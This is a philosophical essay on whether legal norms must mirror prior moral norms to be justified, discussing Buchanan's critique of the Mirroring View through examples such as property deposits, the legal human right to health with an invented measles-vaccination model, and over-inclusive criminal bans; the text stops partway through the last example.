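# Whether legal norms must embody a prior moral standard to be justified

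## The mirroring requirement and the distinctions it depends on

The mirroring requirement is the claim that a legal norm is justified only if it reflects a moral norm that holds before and apart from the law. A legal norm is anything in a legal system that fixes what people must, may or can do, such as the ban on murder, the rule that traffic keeps to one side of the road, a tenant's right to notice, or the power to make a will. Some legal norms have an obvious moral counterpart, as the ban on murder does, since murder was wrong before any legislature banned it. For others the counterpart is hard to identify, and anyone who accepts the requirement must either find one or conclude that the legal norm is unjustified.

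The philosopher Allen Buchanan gave the idea its name, the "Mirroring View", in *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013), where he argued that it is false of international human rights law. Philosophers of criminal law dispute a close relative that they call the mirror principle. Stated for law in general, the requirement is:

> A legal norm L is justified only if it reflects a moral norm M that holds independently of L.

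M holds independently of L if it would still hold had no legislature, court or custom ever adopted L. The norm against torture clearly meets this condition, since torture would be wrong even in a country whose statutes never mentioned it. M is L's moral counterpart when it has the same content as L and addresses the same people. The words "justified" and "reflects" are harder to define, and most disagreement about the requirement is about what one or the other means.

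### Validity, justification and bindingness

Suppose a parliament follows every proper procedure and bans yellow curtains. The ban raises three questions, which can have different answers: whether it is law (validity), whether there was good reason to enact it (justification), and whether householders have a moral duty to take their curtains down (bindingness).

Legal positivists judge a rule's validity by where it came from. In *Positivism and the Inseparability of Law and Morals*, Green (2008) describes one influential form of the view, the sources thesis, which holds that the existence and content of law depend on its sources, such as statutes and precedents, and not on its merits. Under this thesis, inhumanity or inefficiency is no reason to doubt that a rule exists, so the curtain ban counts as law. But the thesis does not cover what a legislature should enact, and Green sees no conflict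 between it and the idea that "Morality sets ideals for law, and law should live up to them."

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Law Theories*, modern natural lawyers agree with positivists that laws depend on social facts for their existence and validity. They ask how such facts can give anyone a sound reason to act, and when serious injustice takes that reason away. They do not read Thomas Aquinas as saying that a law must embody a prior moral standard to be valid, although he wrote in the thirteenth century that a human law which departs from the law of nature is "no longer a law but a perversion of law" (New Advent's English text of *Question 95. Human law*). A positivist about validity can therefore accept the mirroring requirement, which concerns justification, and a natural lawyer can reject it.

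Bindingness needs to be distinguished from both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* distinguishes obligations in the law from obligations to the law. Canada's Criminal Code creates an obligation in the law when it makes advocating genocide an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, though the section never uses the word "duty". Whether anyone has a moral duty to obey Canadian law because it is the law is a separate question about obligations to the law.

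A rule can also be justified without binding on every occasion. Traffic lights are justified, but many people doubt that a driver alone in a desert at three in the morning does wrong by passing a red one. Conversely, a rule may bind even if it is not justified. If a council chooses a clumsy system of parking permits when a better one was available, residents may still have a duty to comply. Natural lawyers explain this by saying that a validly made rule presumptively creates a new moral obligation, and that serious injustice defeats the presumption but clumsiness does not.

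The mirroring requirement concerns only whether a law is justified. A law that fails it is still law, and people may still have to obey it. But if the requirement is true, there is no good reason to have enacted that law or to keep it now.

### The strict version and the grounding version

The phrase "only if" marks a necessary condition, meaning that no law is justified without a moral norm behind it. A sufficient condition would make every moral norm fit to become law. Buchanan describes his opponents as holding both claims. Sangiovanni (2016), in *Are Moral Rights Necessary for the Justification of International Legal Human Rights?*, sets the sufficiency claim aside as plainly false. People have a moral right not to be lied to, but it would be absurd to infer that international law should contain a human right against lies.

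Picking out a more serious class of moral rights, such as those of international concern, does not help either. Sangiovanni argues that until we know how a right would become law and with what consequences, it supplies only a pro tanto reason, one that counts in favour but that other considerations may outweigh. Even legal moralists, who treat the wrongness of conduct as a ground for making it a crime, accept that this ground can be outweighed. Patrick Devlin, the English judge whose lectures of the 1950s and 1960s revived the position, thought adultery was wrong but not a matter for the criminal law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* recounts.

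Therefore, only a justified law with no matching moral norm would be a counterexample to the mirroring requirement, which allows for moral norms that have no matching law.

It is less settled what it takes for a law to "reflect" a moral norm. Buchanan (2018) lists three relations that defenders of the view have in mind. The legal right may have the same scope or content as a moral right, as with the right against torture. It may specify a moral right more concretely, as freedom of the press specifies freedom of expression. Or it may be a useful means of realising a moral right, as a right to vote might serve an underlying right to equal status.

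The strict version of the requirement is met only if a law has the same content as its supposed moral counterpart. This is easy to test by comparing what each forbids, and to whom. Few people hold this position. A reviewer of Buchanan's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews knows of no philosopher who thinks that individual moral rights must underlie every norm of human rights law, which includes time limits and rules on which court may hear a case. Tasioulas, in *Saving Human Rights from Human Rights Law*, holds that the point of human rights law is to give effect to moral rights, but he also denies that the two must match. Law may properly be narrower than morality. For example, a just division of household chores may be a moral right, but courts should not enforce it. Law may also be broader, when a legal right helps people comply with morality even though its content matches no part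 of any moral norm.

Sangiovanni's "Grounding View" keeps the necessity claim but drops the requirement that the moral and legal rights have the same content. The underlying moral right must still be an essential part of the rationale for the legal one. He makes this claim about moral rights and international human rights law. The grounding version of the mirroring requirement extends it to moral norms and law of every kind. It holds that some prior moral norm must be an essential part of the case for L, whatever that norm's exact content.

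"Essential" has to mean that the case for L fails without M. This makes the grounding version much harder to refute than the strict one, because a critic must produce a complete justification in which no prior moral norm is indispensable. This may be impossible if "make people better off" counts as a moral norm, because every sensible law would then depend on one. The requirement would exclude only foolish or wicked laws, which nobody was defending.

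Tasioulas, for another purpose, distinguishes interests from obligations, which a person can breach. Someone who drives a competitor out of business in a fair contest damages the competitor's interests but wrongs nobody. This distinction helps clarify the grounding version, which has a definite meaning only if M is an obligation or a right, and not merely a good that it would be nice to have more of.

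### Choosing one rule among several

Many laws are more precise than any moral norm could be. Aquinas explained this by holding that human law comes from natural law in two ways. A lawmaker may deduce a law, as one deduces "one must not kill" from the principle that one should harm nobody. Or the lawmaker may make a general principle definite, which Aquinas called *determinatio*, usually translated as "specification". Under natural law, wrongdoers should be punished, but human law has to fix the punishment, much as a builder who must build a house still has to settle its shape. A deduced law keeps some of the force of natural law, while a law made by specification has, he wrote, "no other force than that of human law".

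The standard modern example is which side of the road to drive on. Drivers have a duty not to expose others to needless danger, and they had it before there was a highway code. On a two-way road, that duty requires everyone to keep to the same side, but it doesn't determine which side. Britain drives on the left and France on the right, and neither country is making a moral mistake. Driving on the right in Britain is dangerous and wrong only because a rule or custom has settled on the left.

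"Keep left" therefore has no moral counterpart that holds independently of it. The strict version of the requirement implies that the rule is unjustified, which is absurd. For this reason, most statements of the requirement allow for specification, so that L reflects M if L is one of the acceptable ways of making M definite. The grounding version doesn't need this amendment, because the duty not to endanger others is an essential part of the case for having the rule.

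The allowance has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on natural law updates Aquinas's example by replacing the builder with an architect whom a town commissions to design a maternity hospital. Nearly every detail of the design could have been different, but the commission entails that the doors are more than two feet high, and every detail has some rational connection with the commission. Likewise, a legislature chooses freely within a range that it did not set.

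The difficulty starts where the law, as Devlin put it, "must trim the edges" of a moral wrong to draw a line sharp enough for a court to use. If the moral norm is vague at the edge, a sharp line through the vague part specifies the norm. But if the line takes in conduct that the norm clearly permits, the legislature has gone outside the range the norm leaves open. The law is then over-inclusive, meaning that it also forbids acts lacking the feature that made the rule worth having, and it needs a different kind of justification.

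Laws that serve as means to an end raise a similar problem. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz the point that a duty to bring about an end does not make any particular means to it obligatory. A state may have a duty to protect people's physical security, but there are many ways to do that, and the duty alone does not explain why the law should require one rather than another. This gap is harmless when the law settles which side of the road people drive on, because any choice will do as long as someone makes it. When the options differ in how much they burden people, or in whom they burden, the moral norm that set the end leaves much of the justification still to be given.

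### The buyer's deposit

The same reviewer offers a counterexample from English property law. A house sale in England becomes binding when the parties exchange contracts, at which point the buyer pays a deposit. The buyer takes over the property later, at completion. Between the two dates, according to the reviewer, the seller has the right to use the deposit towards buying another property.

A defender of the strict version has to find a moral right with this content. Without a law on the subject, there is no moral right to use the buyer's money in the meantime, because the deposit is there to secure the purchase, and a person holding someone else's security would ordinarily need permission to spend it. Nor is there a moral right that the law should contain such a rule. Nobody has a moral right to the most efficient scheme of property law possible, and England would do no one an injustice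 by abolishing the rule. Yet the rule has sound reasons behind it, since it increases taxable revenue and makes property transactions more efficient, which matters when people are selling one home to pay for the next.

The rule is not a specification of the general duty to respect what belongs to others. Any system of property has to settle who may use what and when, and that duty is compatible with several answers about deposits, but this shows only that the rule is morally permissible. With the side of the road, the duty not to endanger others requires that there be some rule, and the lawmaker supplies it. No duty requires that sellers have access to deposits, and the reasons for choosing this arrangement over the alternatives are convenience and revenue.

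A defender might also appeal to consent. If the seller's right comes from a term in the contract, the buyer has agreed to it, and agreement can give a person a moral right to use another's money. This is a fair reply for those contracts, but it does not cover a rule that comes from the law rather than the contract, and it does not explain why the law should make the arrangement available.

The example also counts against the grounding version, though less decisively. Efficiency is a good, but leaving a market slightly less efficient than it could be breaches no obligation. The efficiency argument for the law would also hold without the tax revenue, so it does not depend on any duty the state may have to pay for courts and hospitals. A defender of the grounding version must either count efficiency as a moral norm, which would make the requirement empty, or limit the requirement to certain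 laws.

Confining it is reasonable because the deposit rule costs the buyer little, whereas a law that sends people to prison or imposes heavy duties on them needs a stronger justification than convenience. The reviewer points out that some legal rights correspond directly to moral ones, such as the rights to own one's clothes and books and not to be murdered, raped or tortured, and concludes that the real question is whether particular legal rights have moral counterparts.

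### Matching reasons instead of matching norms

Raz's account of authority offers a looser link between law and the reasons that exist independently of it. He argued that an authority should act on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. It has legitimate authority over them when they would follow those reasons better by obeying than by relying on their own judgement. A legitimate authority's directive then replaces some of the reasons on which it rests, rather than being weighed alongside them.

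Before any income tax law exists, a resident of a town with roads and a fire brigade has reason to help pay for them, to pay no more than a fair share, and to pay under an arrangement that others will also follow. She has no duty yet to hand over a fifth of her income by the end of January. A law that imposes this duty does not match any duty she already had, but it can still satisfy Raz's test because she will serve her prior reasons better by following it than by working out a contribution for herself.

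Raz's link is also weaker than mirroring because the prior reasons need not be obligations. Buyers and sellers of houses have an interest in sales going through, and an authority that bases a deposit rule on that interest acts on reasons that already apply to them. So the deposit rule can satisfy Raz's condition even though it has no moral counterpart.

Raz's account, however, is mainly about whether a directive binds someone, and that may vary from person to person. If a toxicologist knows better than the ministry which chemicals she can handle safely, the ministry's rule has less authority over her on Raz's test. That would not show that the ministry was wrong to make the rule for everyone.

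In *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*, Besson applies a view of this kind to human rights. She argues that for the law to have the authority it claims, the reasons it gives should match moral reasons that apply to people independently of the law. She agrees with Buchanan that the correspondence need not be mirror-like. She also drops the demand that the moral right come first. On her account, the moral right to take part in democratic government cannot exist without political institutions and arises together with the legal right. Her view still ties legal rights closely to moral rights, but without the demand for priority it is a different and milder thesis than the mirroring requirement.

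### Legal obligation as a kind of moral obligation

Everything so far assumes that one can read what a law requires from the statute or judgment and then look for a moral norm to compare it with. In *The Prism of Rules*, Greenberg (2007) calls the underlying assumption the Pronouncement View, the view that the content of what legal authorities have pronounced determines the content of the law. He doubts this view and thinks most legal theorists hold it without noticing.

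The best-known dissenter is Ronald Dworkin, who in his later work described law as a branch of political morality. On Greenberg's reading, Dworkin held that the law consists of the principles that best justify a community's legal practices, past and present. A standard belongs to the law because of its role in that justification, whether or not any authority announced it.

Greenberg starts from a hypothesis he calls concurrence, which holds that a legal system is supposed to arrange matters so that for every legal obligation there is a moral obligation with the same content, though not the reverse. He means this as a claim about the nature of law, comparable to the claim that beliefs are supposed to be true. A legal system can fall short of this standard, just as beliefs can be false. A system does not achieve concurrence by creating a moral reason to comply merely through threats of serious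 force. In later work he went further and identified legal obligations with the moral obligations that legal institutions bring about in the proper way.

On this view, the legal obligation is itself a moral obligation, so every legal obligation trivially matches a moral one with the same content. The strict version of the requirement still cannot be met, because it also demands that the moral obligation hold independently of the law. The moral obligation arises when a legislature acts and changes people's situation, as the duty to keep left does, so it depends on the law.

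Something close to the grounding version remains. A moral principle that does not depend on the statute, such as that one should not endanger others or should do one's part in a fair scheme, has to explain why passing the statute changed anyone's obligations. But this view merges validity with bindingness. If the ban on yellow curtains creates no moral obligation, it creates no legal one either, which most lawyers would find hard to accept.

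### Two senses of "independent"

The public often calls for independent standards when it distrusts the people who run something dangerous, but "independent" has two meanings here. A standard is morally independent if its justification does not depend on any law or authority having adopted it. It is institutionally independent if someone other than the party it binds sets or checks it.

A standard can be morally independent, institutionally independent, or both. A surgeon's resolution never to operate drunk is morally independent, but it has no institutional independence because the surgeon answers to nobody for keeping it. A national standards body's rule on the shape of electrical plugs is institutionally independent, because the manufacturers did not write it. It is not morally independent, because before its adoption there was no reason to prefer those pins to some others. The ban on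 torture under the European Convention on Human Rights has both properties, since torture is wrong whatever the treaties contain, and a court outside the accused government decides whether that government has practised it.

The mirroring requirement concerns only moral independence. Institutional independence addresses a different worry, that people who write their own rules will write lax ones or judge themselves too kindly. Having an outside body write the rules may solve that problem without bringing them any closer to moral norms, because an outside body can also choose badly.

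The two senses are connected when the content of a rule has to be specified. Where morality fixes that content, as with torture, an honest insider and an honest outsider should arrive at the same text, and the outsider is mainly useful for checking compliance. If morality instead allows a range of rules, an insider can choose the least burdensome one without making a moral error that a critic could point to, so it matters much more who chooses.

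## The legal human right to health

Unlike the rule about buyers' deposits, which costs almost nobody anything, the legal human right to health obliges governments to tax their citizens and spend the money on clinics, staff and vaccines. It therefore needs a stronger justification than convenience. Allen Buchanan made it a leading example in his case against the Mirroring View because he thinks it demands far more than any moral right could.

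The phrase "human rights" can refer to moral or legal rights. In his *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse* (2017), Buchanan defines moral human rights as the rights people have by virtue of their humanity, an idea one can explain without mentioning states. Legal human rights are the ones in international human rights law, and their duties fall chiefly on states. Philosophers dispute whether there is a moral human right to health, but anyone can check whether there is a legal one by reading a treaty.

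### What the treaty requires

Article 12 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard" of physical and mental health. States must take steps to reduce stillbirths and infant deaths, improve environmental and industrial hygiene, prevent and treat epidemic and other diseases, and create conditions in which everyone who is ill can get medical attention. Under Article 2, a state must use the maximum of its available resources to move progressively towards full realisation of the right, so a country with few hospitals is not in breach merely because it is poor.

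This wording leaves a lot open. *General Comment No. 14* (2000), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the treaty, tries to clarify it. It defines the right to health as a right to the facilities, goods, services and conditions that health depends on. It rejects a right to be healthy, since no state can protect people from their genes or from every cause of illness. States must respect the right to health (for instance, by not marketing unsafe drugs), protect it against third parties, and fulfil it.

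The duty to fulfil is the most expensive. According to the Committee, it requires states to provide immunisation programmes against the major infectious diseases, train doctors and supply enough hospitals and clinics. The Committee lists some obligations as core, such as access to health services without discrimination, essential drugs and a national public health strategy, and holds that no state can excuse a failure to meet them. It places immunisation in a second list, of obligations "of comparable priority", to which this rule does not extend. A government that cannot afford vaccines must still show that it has made every effort to use the resources it has.

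### Buchanan's argument

The course notes *Legal Rights, Moral Rights, and International Human Rights* (2020) reproduce the central passages of *The Heart of Human Rights*. Set out in steps, the argument is as follows:

1. A moral right exists only if someone owes its holder the corresponding duties.
2. Something about the holder alone must justify those duties.
3. The legal right to health imposes duties that take large public spending and limit many people's liberty.
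4. Nothing about any single person is important enough to justify duties on that scale.
5. So nobody has a moral right as extensive as the legal right to health.
6. The interests of large numbers of people are important enough to justify those duties.
7. So the legal right can be justified although no moral right matches it.

Buchanan expresses the condition in step 2 by saying that moral rights are "solely subject-grounded". A duty corresponding to a right has a direction, meaning that it is owed to someone in particular. For example, a borrower who keeps the money wrongs the lender, who is owed repayment, but not the lender's nephew, who was hoping for a loan from the same funds and may lose just as much. Buchanan reasons that if a duty is owed to one person in particular, its justification has to lie in something about that person.

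*Legal Rights, Moral Rights, and International Human Rights* quotes Buchanan's statement of step 4: "No matter who you are, you are not important enough" to ground the duties behind a modern welfare state. He means that no feature of a person, including their interests and autonomy, could ground those duties. This claim allows for a moral right to health, but a narrower one than a reasonable legal right would be.

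At step 6, the law also adds assurance that others will contribute. Suppose ten households need a doctor, and each would have to pay a tenth of the doctor's salary. If one household pays and the other nine refuse, it loses its money and still has no doctor, so its duty to pay is doubtful. A law that makes all ten contribute removes this objection. Buchanan concludes that legal duties can be more demanding than moral ones, since people may owe more when they are assured that others will do their part. A tax-funded system also spreads the cost fairly, which scattered acts of charity cannot do.

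*Human Rights Law Without Natural Moral Rights* (Cruft 2015), a review of Buchanan's book, quotes his first definition of the Mirroring View, on which justifying a legal human right "typically" involves showing that a corresponding moral right exists. The word "typically" allows for two exceptions, legal rights that specify a moral right and legal rights that are useful for realising one.

The first exception does not help much with health, because specifying a moral right makes it more precise without enlarging it. If people have a moral right that bystanders call an ambulance for them, specifying that right does not turn it into a right to a network of teaching hospitals. The second exception covers much more, because a hospital network is a useful means to almost any right concerning life or health. By 2017 Buchanan had included both relations in the Mirroring View itself, as alternative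 ways for a legal right to satisfy it. This makes the view easier to satisfy, so his denial of it is a stronger claim. He now has to hold that the legal right to health would be justified even if it served no moral right, and he does hold that realising moral rights is only one of several moral aims of human rights law.

In this sense, he thinks a moral right is unnecessary. Besson gives solidarity as an example of a different moral consideration that could support a legal right to healthcare. He also thinks a moral right is insufficient, for two reasons. First, a state may have good grounds for leaving a moral right out of the law, as with the right not to be lied to. Second, where a moral right to health does exist, it would justify only part of what the legal right demands.

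In *Taking international legality seriously*, Buchanan and Sreenivasan hold that a moral right against imprisonment for debt is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a legal human right against it. It is easy to believe that the moral right isn't necessary. A debtor in prison cannot earn the money to repay anyone, and a government could sensibly ban the practice for that reason without deciding whether it violates the debtor's moral rights.

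### A measles vaccination programme

Vaccination is a good test of step 4, because part of what a vaccination programme produces cannot be handed out one person at a time. Let R be the number of people whom one infected person infects, on average, in a population where nobody is immune. If a fraction p of the population is immune, each case leads to only R × (1 − p) new ones. An outbreak dies out when this figure falls below one, which happens once p exceeds the herd-immunity threshold:

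> threshold = 1 − 1/R

Estimates of R for measles usually fall between 12 and 18. With R at 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or about 93 per cent. Two doses of vaccine protect roughly 97 per cent of those who receive them, so a country has to vaccinate about 96 per cent of its people to reach the threshold. The formula assumes that people mix evenly, so where unvaccinated families live close together, an outbreak can spread among them even if national coverage is that high.

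In an invented country of ten million people, 100,000 children are born each year. Without vaccination, nearly all of them would catch measles, and suppose that one in a thousand would die. A vaccination programme costs €5 million a year, or €50 a child. The health service spends up to €2 million to prevent one death, so by its own standard the protection is worth €2,000 to each child (a thousandth of €2 million). The programme costs 2,500 times what one child gains, but the children's combined gain is €200 million, forty times the cost. These two ratios illustrate Buchanan's steps 4 and 6.

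The first ratio is misleading, though, because vaccinating one child doesn't require spending €5 million. Each child's doses cost €50 and are worth €2,000 to her. A defender of the Mirroring View can say that each child has a moral right to vaccination, grounded in her own interest, and that the programme is what it takes to honour 100,000 such rights. Buchanan can reply that the €50 is so low only because the state already has refrigerated transport, trained nurses and bulk contracts. That is true, but sharing these fixed costs makes each right cheaper to honour without changing whose interest it protects.

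Buchanan's argument is stronger for a child who has leukaemia. Doctors cannot give him the measles vaccine because it contains live virus, so his safety depends on the immunity of the people around him. To protect him, the state has to get about 96 per cent of everyone else vaccinated. His interest alone does not justify this programme, because even if measles had a one in ten chance of killing him, his protection would be worth €200,000 by the health service's standard, a twenty-fifth of what the programme costs each year.

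One could object that this weighs one child's benefit against the sum of everybody's costs. Contractualist moral theories instead compare people's claims one at a time. The programme costs each resident 50 cents a year, and the child's complaint about a one-in-ten chance of death is far more serious than any one resident's complaint about paying that. On that comparison the child's claim prevails, and step 4 looks false.

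But thousands of other people have rare diseases, live far from a hospital or need an expensive drug, and each could also ask every resident for 50 cents. How much any one of them can reasonably demand depends on how many others are asking, so facts about the child alone do not determine the size of the duty. Step 4 is therefore plausible for herd immunity, research and large hospitals, which serve many people at once, but much less plausible for care that a nurse can deliver to one patient.

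The programme restricts liberty less than step 3 suggests. The Committee requires states to provide immunisation, but it permits coercive treatment only in exceptional cases, for mental illness or to control communicable disease. Where vaccination is voluntary, the main restriction is the tax. But voluntary programmes depend heavily on assurance that others will take part. When few other people are vaccinated, one more vaccination does little for the child with leukaemia, and a parent might fairly ask why her family should be the one to make the effort.

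### Whether states really have these duties

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes step 3, arguing that General Comment 14 is not law because UN committees have no authority to issue binding judgments, and that Buchanan has mistaken activists' language for legal duties. Where treaties do give courts binding authority, as in Europe and the Americas, the reviewer finds the duties much narrower and much closer to moral rights. For example, nobody in Europe has a legal human right to have the state spend a particular sum on hiring police. But if state agents have probably kidnapped someone, the victim has a right to an effective investigation, which the state owes her because of the wrong done to her.

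The reviewer is right about the status of general comments. But the reviewer's example of inflated language, "the highest attainable standard of health", comes from Article 12 of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, which binds the states that ratified it. The Covenant also requires states to control epidemic diseases, and it is hard to see how a state could control measles without vaccinating people. The line between enforceable and unenforceable rights has also moved. A Cambodian edition of the Covenant records that in December 2008 the General Assembly adopted an additional protocol under which individuals can bring complaints. The Committee's findings on those complaints are still not court judgments, so the reviewer's contrast partly holds.

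States can also make a vague treaty more specific through their later agreements and practice. After the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, Forman, Al-Alami and Fajber (2022) applied this method in *An Inquiry into State Agreement and Practice on the International Law Status*. They used the rules of interpretation in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to ask whether states have come to interpret the Covenant as including a right to medicines. If they have for a given medicine or vaccine, states have a legal duty regardless of the standing of the Committee's comments.

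Tasioulas thinks the deeper mistake in General Comment 14 is that the Committee confuses the right to health with the interest in health. It treats education, privacy and freedom from torture as parts of the right to health because they affect people's health, although each is a separate right. It also demands too much. Commentators have pointed out that even the richest societies would struggle to meet the core obligation to adopt an evidence-based national health strategy. For Tasioulas, an interest gives rise to a right only if it justifies an obligation that someone can carry out, that does not burden people excessively, and that is consistent with other rights.

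Tasioulas and Buchanan both see a gap between the law and the moral right. Tasioulas wants to bring the law back into line with the morality he thinks it exists to serve, while Buchanan takes the gap as evidence that the law has other justifications. Tasioulas objects that a theory appealing to values such as welfare or equal status has to specify how much of them the law must secure, and that it will then usually fall back on moral rights. Buchanan can partly answer this with the measles figures, which support a programme up to the point where further spending would do more good elsewhere. Finding that point doesn't require any appeal to rights. But the figures don't determine what the law owes to someone whose care fails that test.

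The dispute over the treaty matters less for the mirroring requirement than it does for human rights lawyers. Even if international law demanded only emergency treatment, many countries would still have domestic statutes that set up public hospitals and vaccination programmes. Few people think those statutes unjustified, and steps 4 to 7 apply to them just as well.

### A smaller moral right behind the legal one

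Other critics accept that the law demands more than any moral right does, but argue that a moral right still underlies it. Cruft suggests two such rights that rest on the individual alone: a right not to have disease inflicted by others, and a right to emergency medical help when giving it would not burden the helper much. The legal duties to build hospitals and vaccinate whole populations could then count as an amplification of these modest rights.

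Cruft recognises a problem with his own suggestion. If the legal right gets its importance from its moral core, duties further from the core should be less urgent, and vaccination programmes would matter less than refraining from infecting people. This ranking looks wrong in the invented country, where measles would kill a hundred children a year and hardly any of those deaths would involve someone inflicting the disease on purpose.

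He also thinks we would lose something by giving up the Mirroring View, and quotes the legal philosopher David Luban, who joked that nobody will ever found a "Transnational Legal Claim Rights Watch". People put great moral weight on human rights because they take them to be closely tied to something basic about humanity. This is good evidence about why the words "human rights" move people, but weaker evidence about justification, as Luban partly concedes when he adds that people may think so "rightly or wrongly". He too rejects the Mirroring View in the end.

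Sangiovanni's Grounding View is weaker than Cruft's amplification, since it requires only that the moral right be essential to the case for the legal one. In his notes to *Are Moral Rights Necessary for the Justification of International Legal Human Rights?*, Sangiovanni adds that the argument does not depend on grounding rights in interests and would still hold if they were grounded in status.

To test whether a moral right to emergency help is essential, suppose that nobody has one. The measles programme would still save a hundred lives a year at 50 cents a head, which seems a sufficient reason to have it. Sangiovanni could answer that this justifies a policy, not a human right. A policy can stop when the money would do more good elsewhere, whereas a right belongs to each person, including those who are expensive to reach. This is a good answer, but it suggests that what the justification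 lacks is equality, to which a right to emergency help contributes nothing.

Jesse Tomalty takes a position between Buchanan and his opponents. *Justifying International Legal Human Rights* (2016) rejects the Mirroring View but holds that moral human rights remain relevant to the content of legal ones and central to their justification. Tomalty is right that moral rights could still matter even if some legal rights lack a moral counterpart, and Cruft notes that Buchanan himself lets some legal rights reflect moral ones. It is harder to say how much of the legal right to health this moral core could explain.

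A more recent article, *Health, healthcare, and public health as objects of (human) rights*, describes the trade-off in looking for a core. Narrower rights, such as a right to healthcare, avoid some of the philosophical difficulties but may fail to secure the health outcomes that advocates want. With measles, for example, a right to a hospital bed is easier to ground in the patient than a right to herd immunity. But measles has no cure, and a hospital bed helps a child much less than never catching the disease.

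### Moral rights that begin with the law

One could also reject step 2 and let a person's moral right rest partly on what it does for other people. Cruft considers this option but finds it difficult, because a person's interest in not being tortured seems enough to explain the right against torture, whether or not the right also serves the public. Tasioulas does not support this option, since he also traces a duty owed to a right-holder to some interest or value in that person and not in a collectivity. To resist Buchanan, Tasioulas has to deny step 4, and he has argued elsewhere that individuals can have a right to share in common goods such as herd immunity against diphtheria.

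But Cruft argues, against Buchanan, that justified legal rights, once created, become part of what people owe one another morally. If someone sprays graffiti on Cruft's barn, the vandal wrongs him morally, even if his ownership is purely a creation of property law. Buchanan seems to suggest that officials could owe someone a justified legal duty without owing it to her morally, which Cruft calls misleading.

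Besson centres her account on this observation. She distinguishes natural-moral rights, which need no institutions, from conventional-moral rights, which depend on a social practice. Property is a conventional-moral right, and so is democratic participation, which arises together with the law. Social and economic rights such as the right to health are difficult to explain in purely natural terms, so she treats them as largely conventional. On her account, the morality of human rights can therefore include the costly duties that Buchanan wanted to justify from outside it.

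Her view explains a kind of wrong that the measles figures leave out. Suppose the country has a vaccination programme and a nurse takes a bribe to skip one village. The children there have been wronged, even if the national figures barely change. They can complain of more than lower total benefits, because they had a claim to the vaccine and an official ignored it.

The explanation does not apply to a country with no programme. The conventional right does not exist there yet, so it cannot be the legislature's reason for creating it. The legislature's reasons have to be each child's interest in the practice and the collective good that the practice would produce, which Besson says are exactly what conventional rights protect. She and Buchanan therefore cite much the same reasons for passing the law, and their disagreement is about how judges and officials should reason once it is in force.

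### The right to be treated as an equal

The Notre Dame reviewer's second reply does not depend on the state of the treaties. The reviewer argues that governments have a duty to distribute their resources in a way that treats people as equals, and that every individual has a corresponding right. This right rests on a person's status rather than on an amount of benefit that could be weighed against the cost of a hospital. The reviewer thinks the right can therefore justify extensive duties, including duties to invest in health, and that this makes Buchanan's attack much weaker.

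Suppose that 2,000 of the 100,000 children born each year belong to nomadic families, and that reaching them costs €500 each, or €1 million in total. The country can vaccinate 96 per cent of its population without them. Vaccinating them would save at most two lives a year, while spending the €1 million on city hospitals would save five. If only the interests of large numbers of people justified the right to health, the government should spend the money in the cities. Yet the United Nations Covenant guarantees its rights without discrimination, and the Committee says that health services must be within safe physical reach of everyone, especially marginalised groups. Many people would agree that the nomadic children should be vaccinated despite the cost of reaching them. Their equal status explains this, since counting the lives saved would favour the cities.

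The argument from equality also has a weakness, because a government that vaccinates nobody treats everybody alike. The reviewer can answer that treating people as equals is a matter of attitude and does not mean giving everyone the same. A government that let a hundred children die each year to save its citizens 50 cents would show contempt for those children. Even so, a government that shows equal concern can still choose between vaccines, clean water and safer roads, and equal concern does not determine how many hospitals are enough. The right to be treated as an equal is part of the case for the legal right to health, but the two rights have very different contents.

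Buchanan's position is closer to this than the quarrel suggests. In his 2017 reply he says that the two main functions of human rights law are to secure the conditions of a decent life for everyone and to affirm and protect everyone's equal status. He thinks the second does not reduce to the first. A highly paid executive who earns a little less than her male colleagues has access to a decent life, but the law still rightly protects her. Cruft doubts that this shows equal status to be a separate function, since rights against discrimination also make a decent life more likely, and no right guarantees a decent life. The case of the nomadic children supports Buchanan on this point, because a government concerned only with how many people live decently would send the money to the cities.

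Cruft also observes that Buchanan's argument for equal status could be turned into an argument for a moral right to equal status, which human rights law ought to reflect. That would bring back mirroring for at least some of the law. Buchanan says he is agnostic about whether the best justification of the system will include a short list of moral human rights or can rely on moral duties and values alone. He adds that almost everything else that matters in his book, including the account of the two functions, stands whether or not the critique of the Mirroring View succeeds. Conversely, Risse (2017) argues in *Approaching Human Rights Law Philosophically* that Buchanan's positive account gets no support from the defeat of the Mirroring View.

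The choice between rights and duties matters a great deal to a theory of human rights, but less to the mirroring requirement, which requires only some prior moral norm. The legal right to health fails the strict version of this requirement, because no moral norm that holds before the law requires a state to train doctors or to vaccinate 96 per cent of its people. Even if there were such a norm, it would not be a more specific form of any claim a single patient could make.

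The grounding version is more plausible here than in the case of the buyer's deposit, where no obligation was involved. People who could prevent a hundred children's deaths each year while giving up very little, but decline to organise the effort, do seem to breach an obligation. Buchanan describes the welfare state as a way to coordinate beneficence. If beneficence is a duty, it is a moral norm prior to the law and supports most of the programme. The duty to treat people as equals supports extending the programme to the nomadic families.

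## A criminal ban that also covers people who would do no harm

The mirroring requirement is most plausible in criminal law, because a conviction can take away a person's liberty and reputation, whereas a vaccination programme takes a little money from everyone. Yet many criminal laws also cover people who would do no harm, and Edwards and Yusari (2023), in *The Internal Morality of Criminal Law*, describe a case in which such a law seems justified.

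Several manufacturers make drugs for a serious disease, and a new process would lower their costs. Experts can use the process safely, but anyone else will produce drugs that seriously harm patients. Some manufacturers have the expertise, others wrongly believe they have it, and the state cannot reliably tell them apart in advance. The legislature could criminalise only dangerous use of the process, or all use of it.

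The narrower offence would protect few patients, though it sounds fairer. An incompetent maker who believes her methods are safe will not think that a ban on dangerous use applies to her. But she knows which process she is using, so she can obey a ban on any use of that process if she wants to avoid prosecution. A defence of safe use would undo much of this benefit, because she would expect to qualify for the defence.

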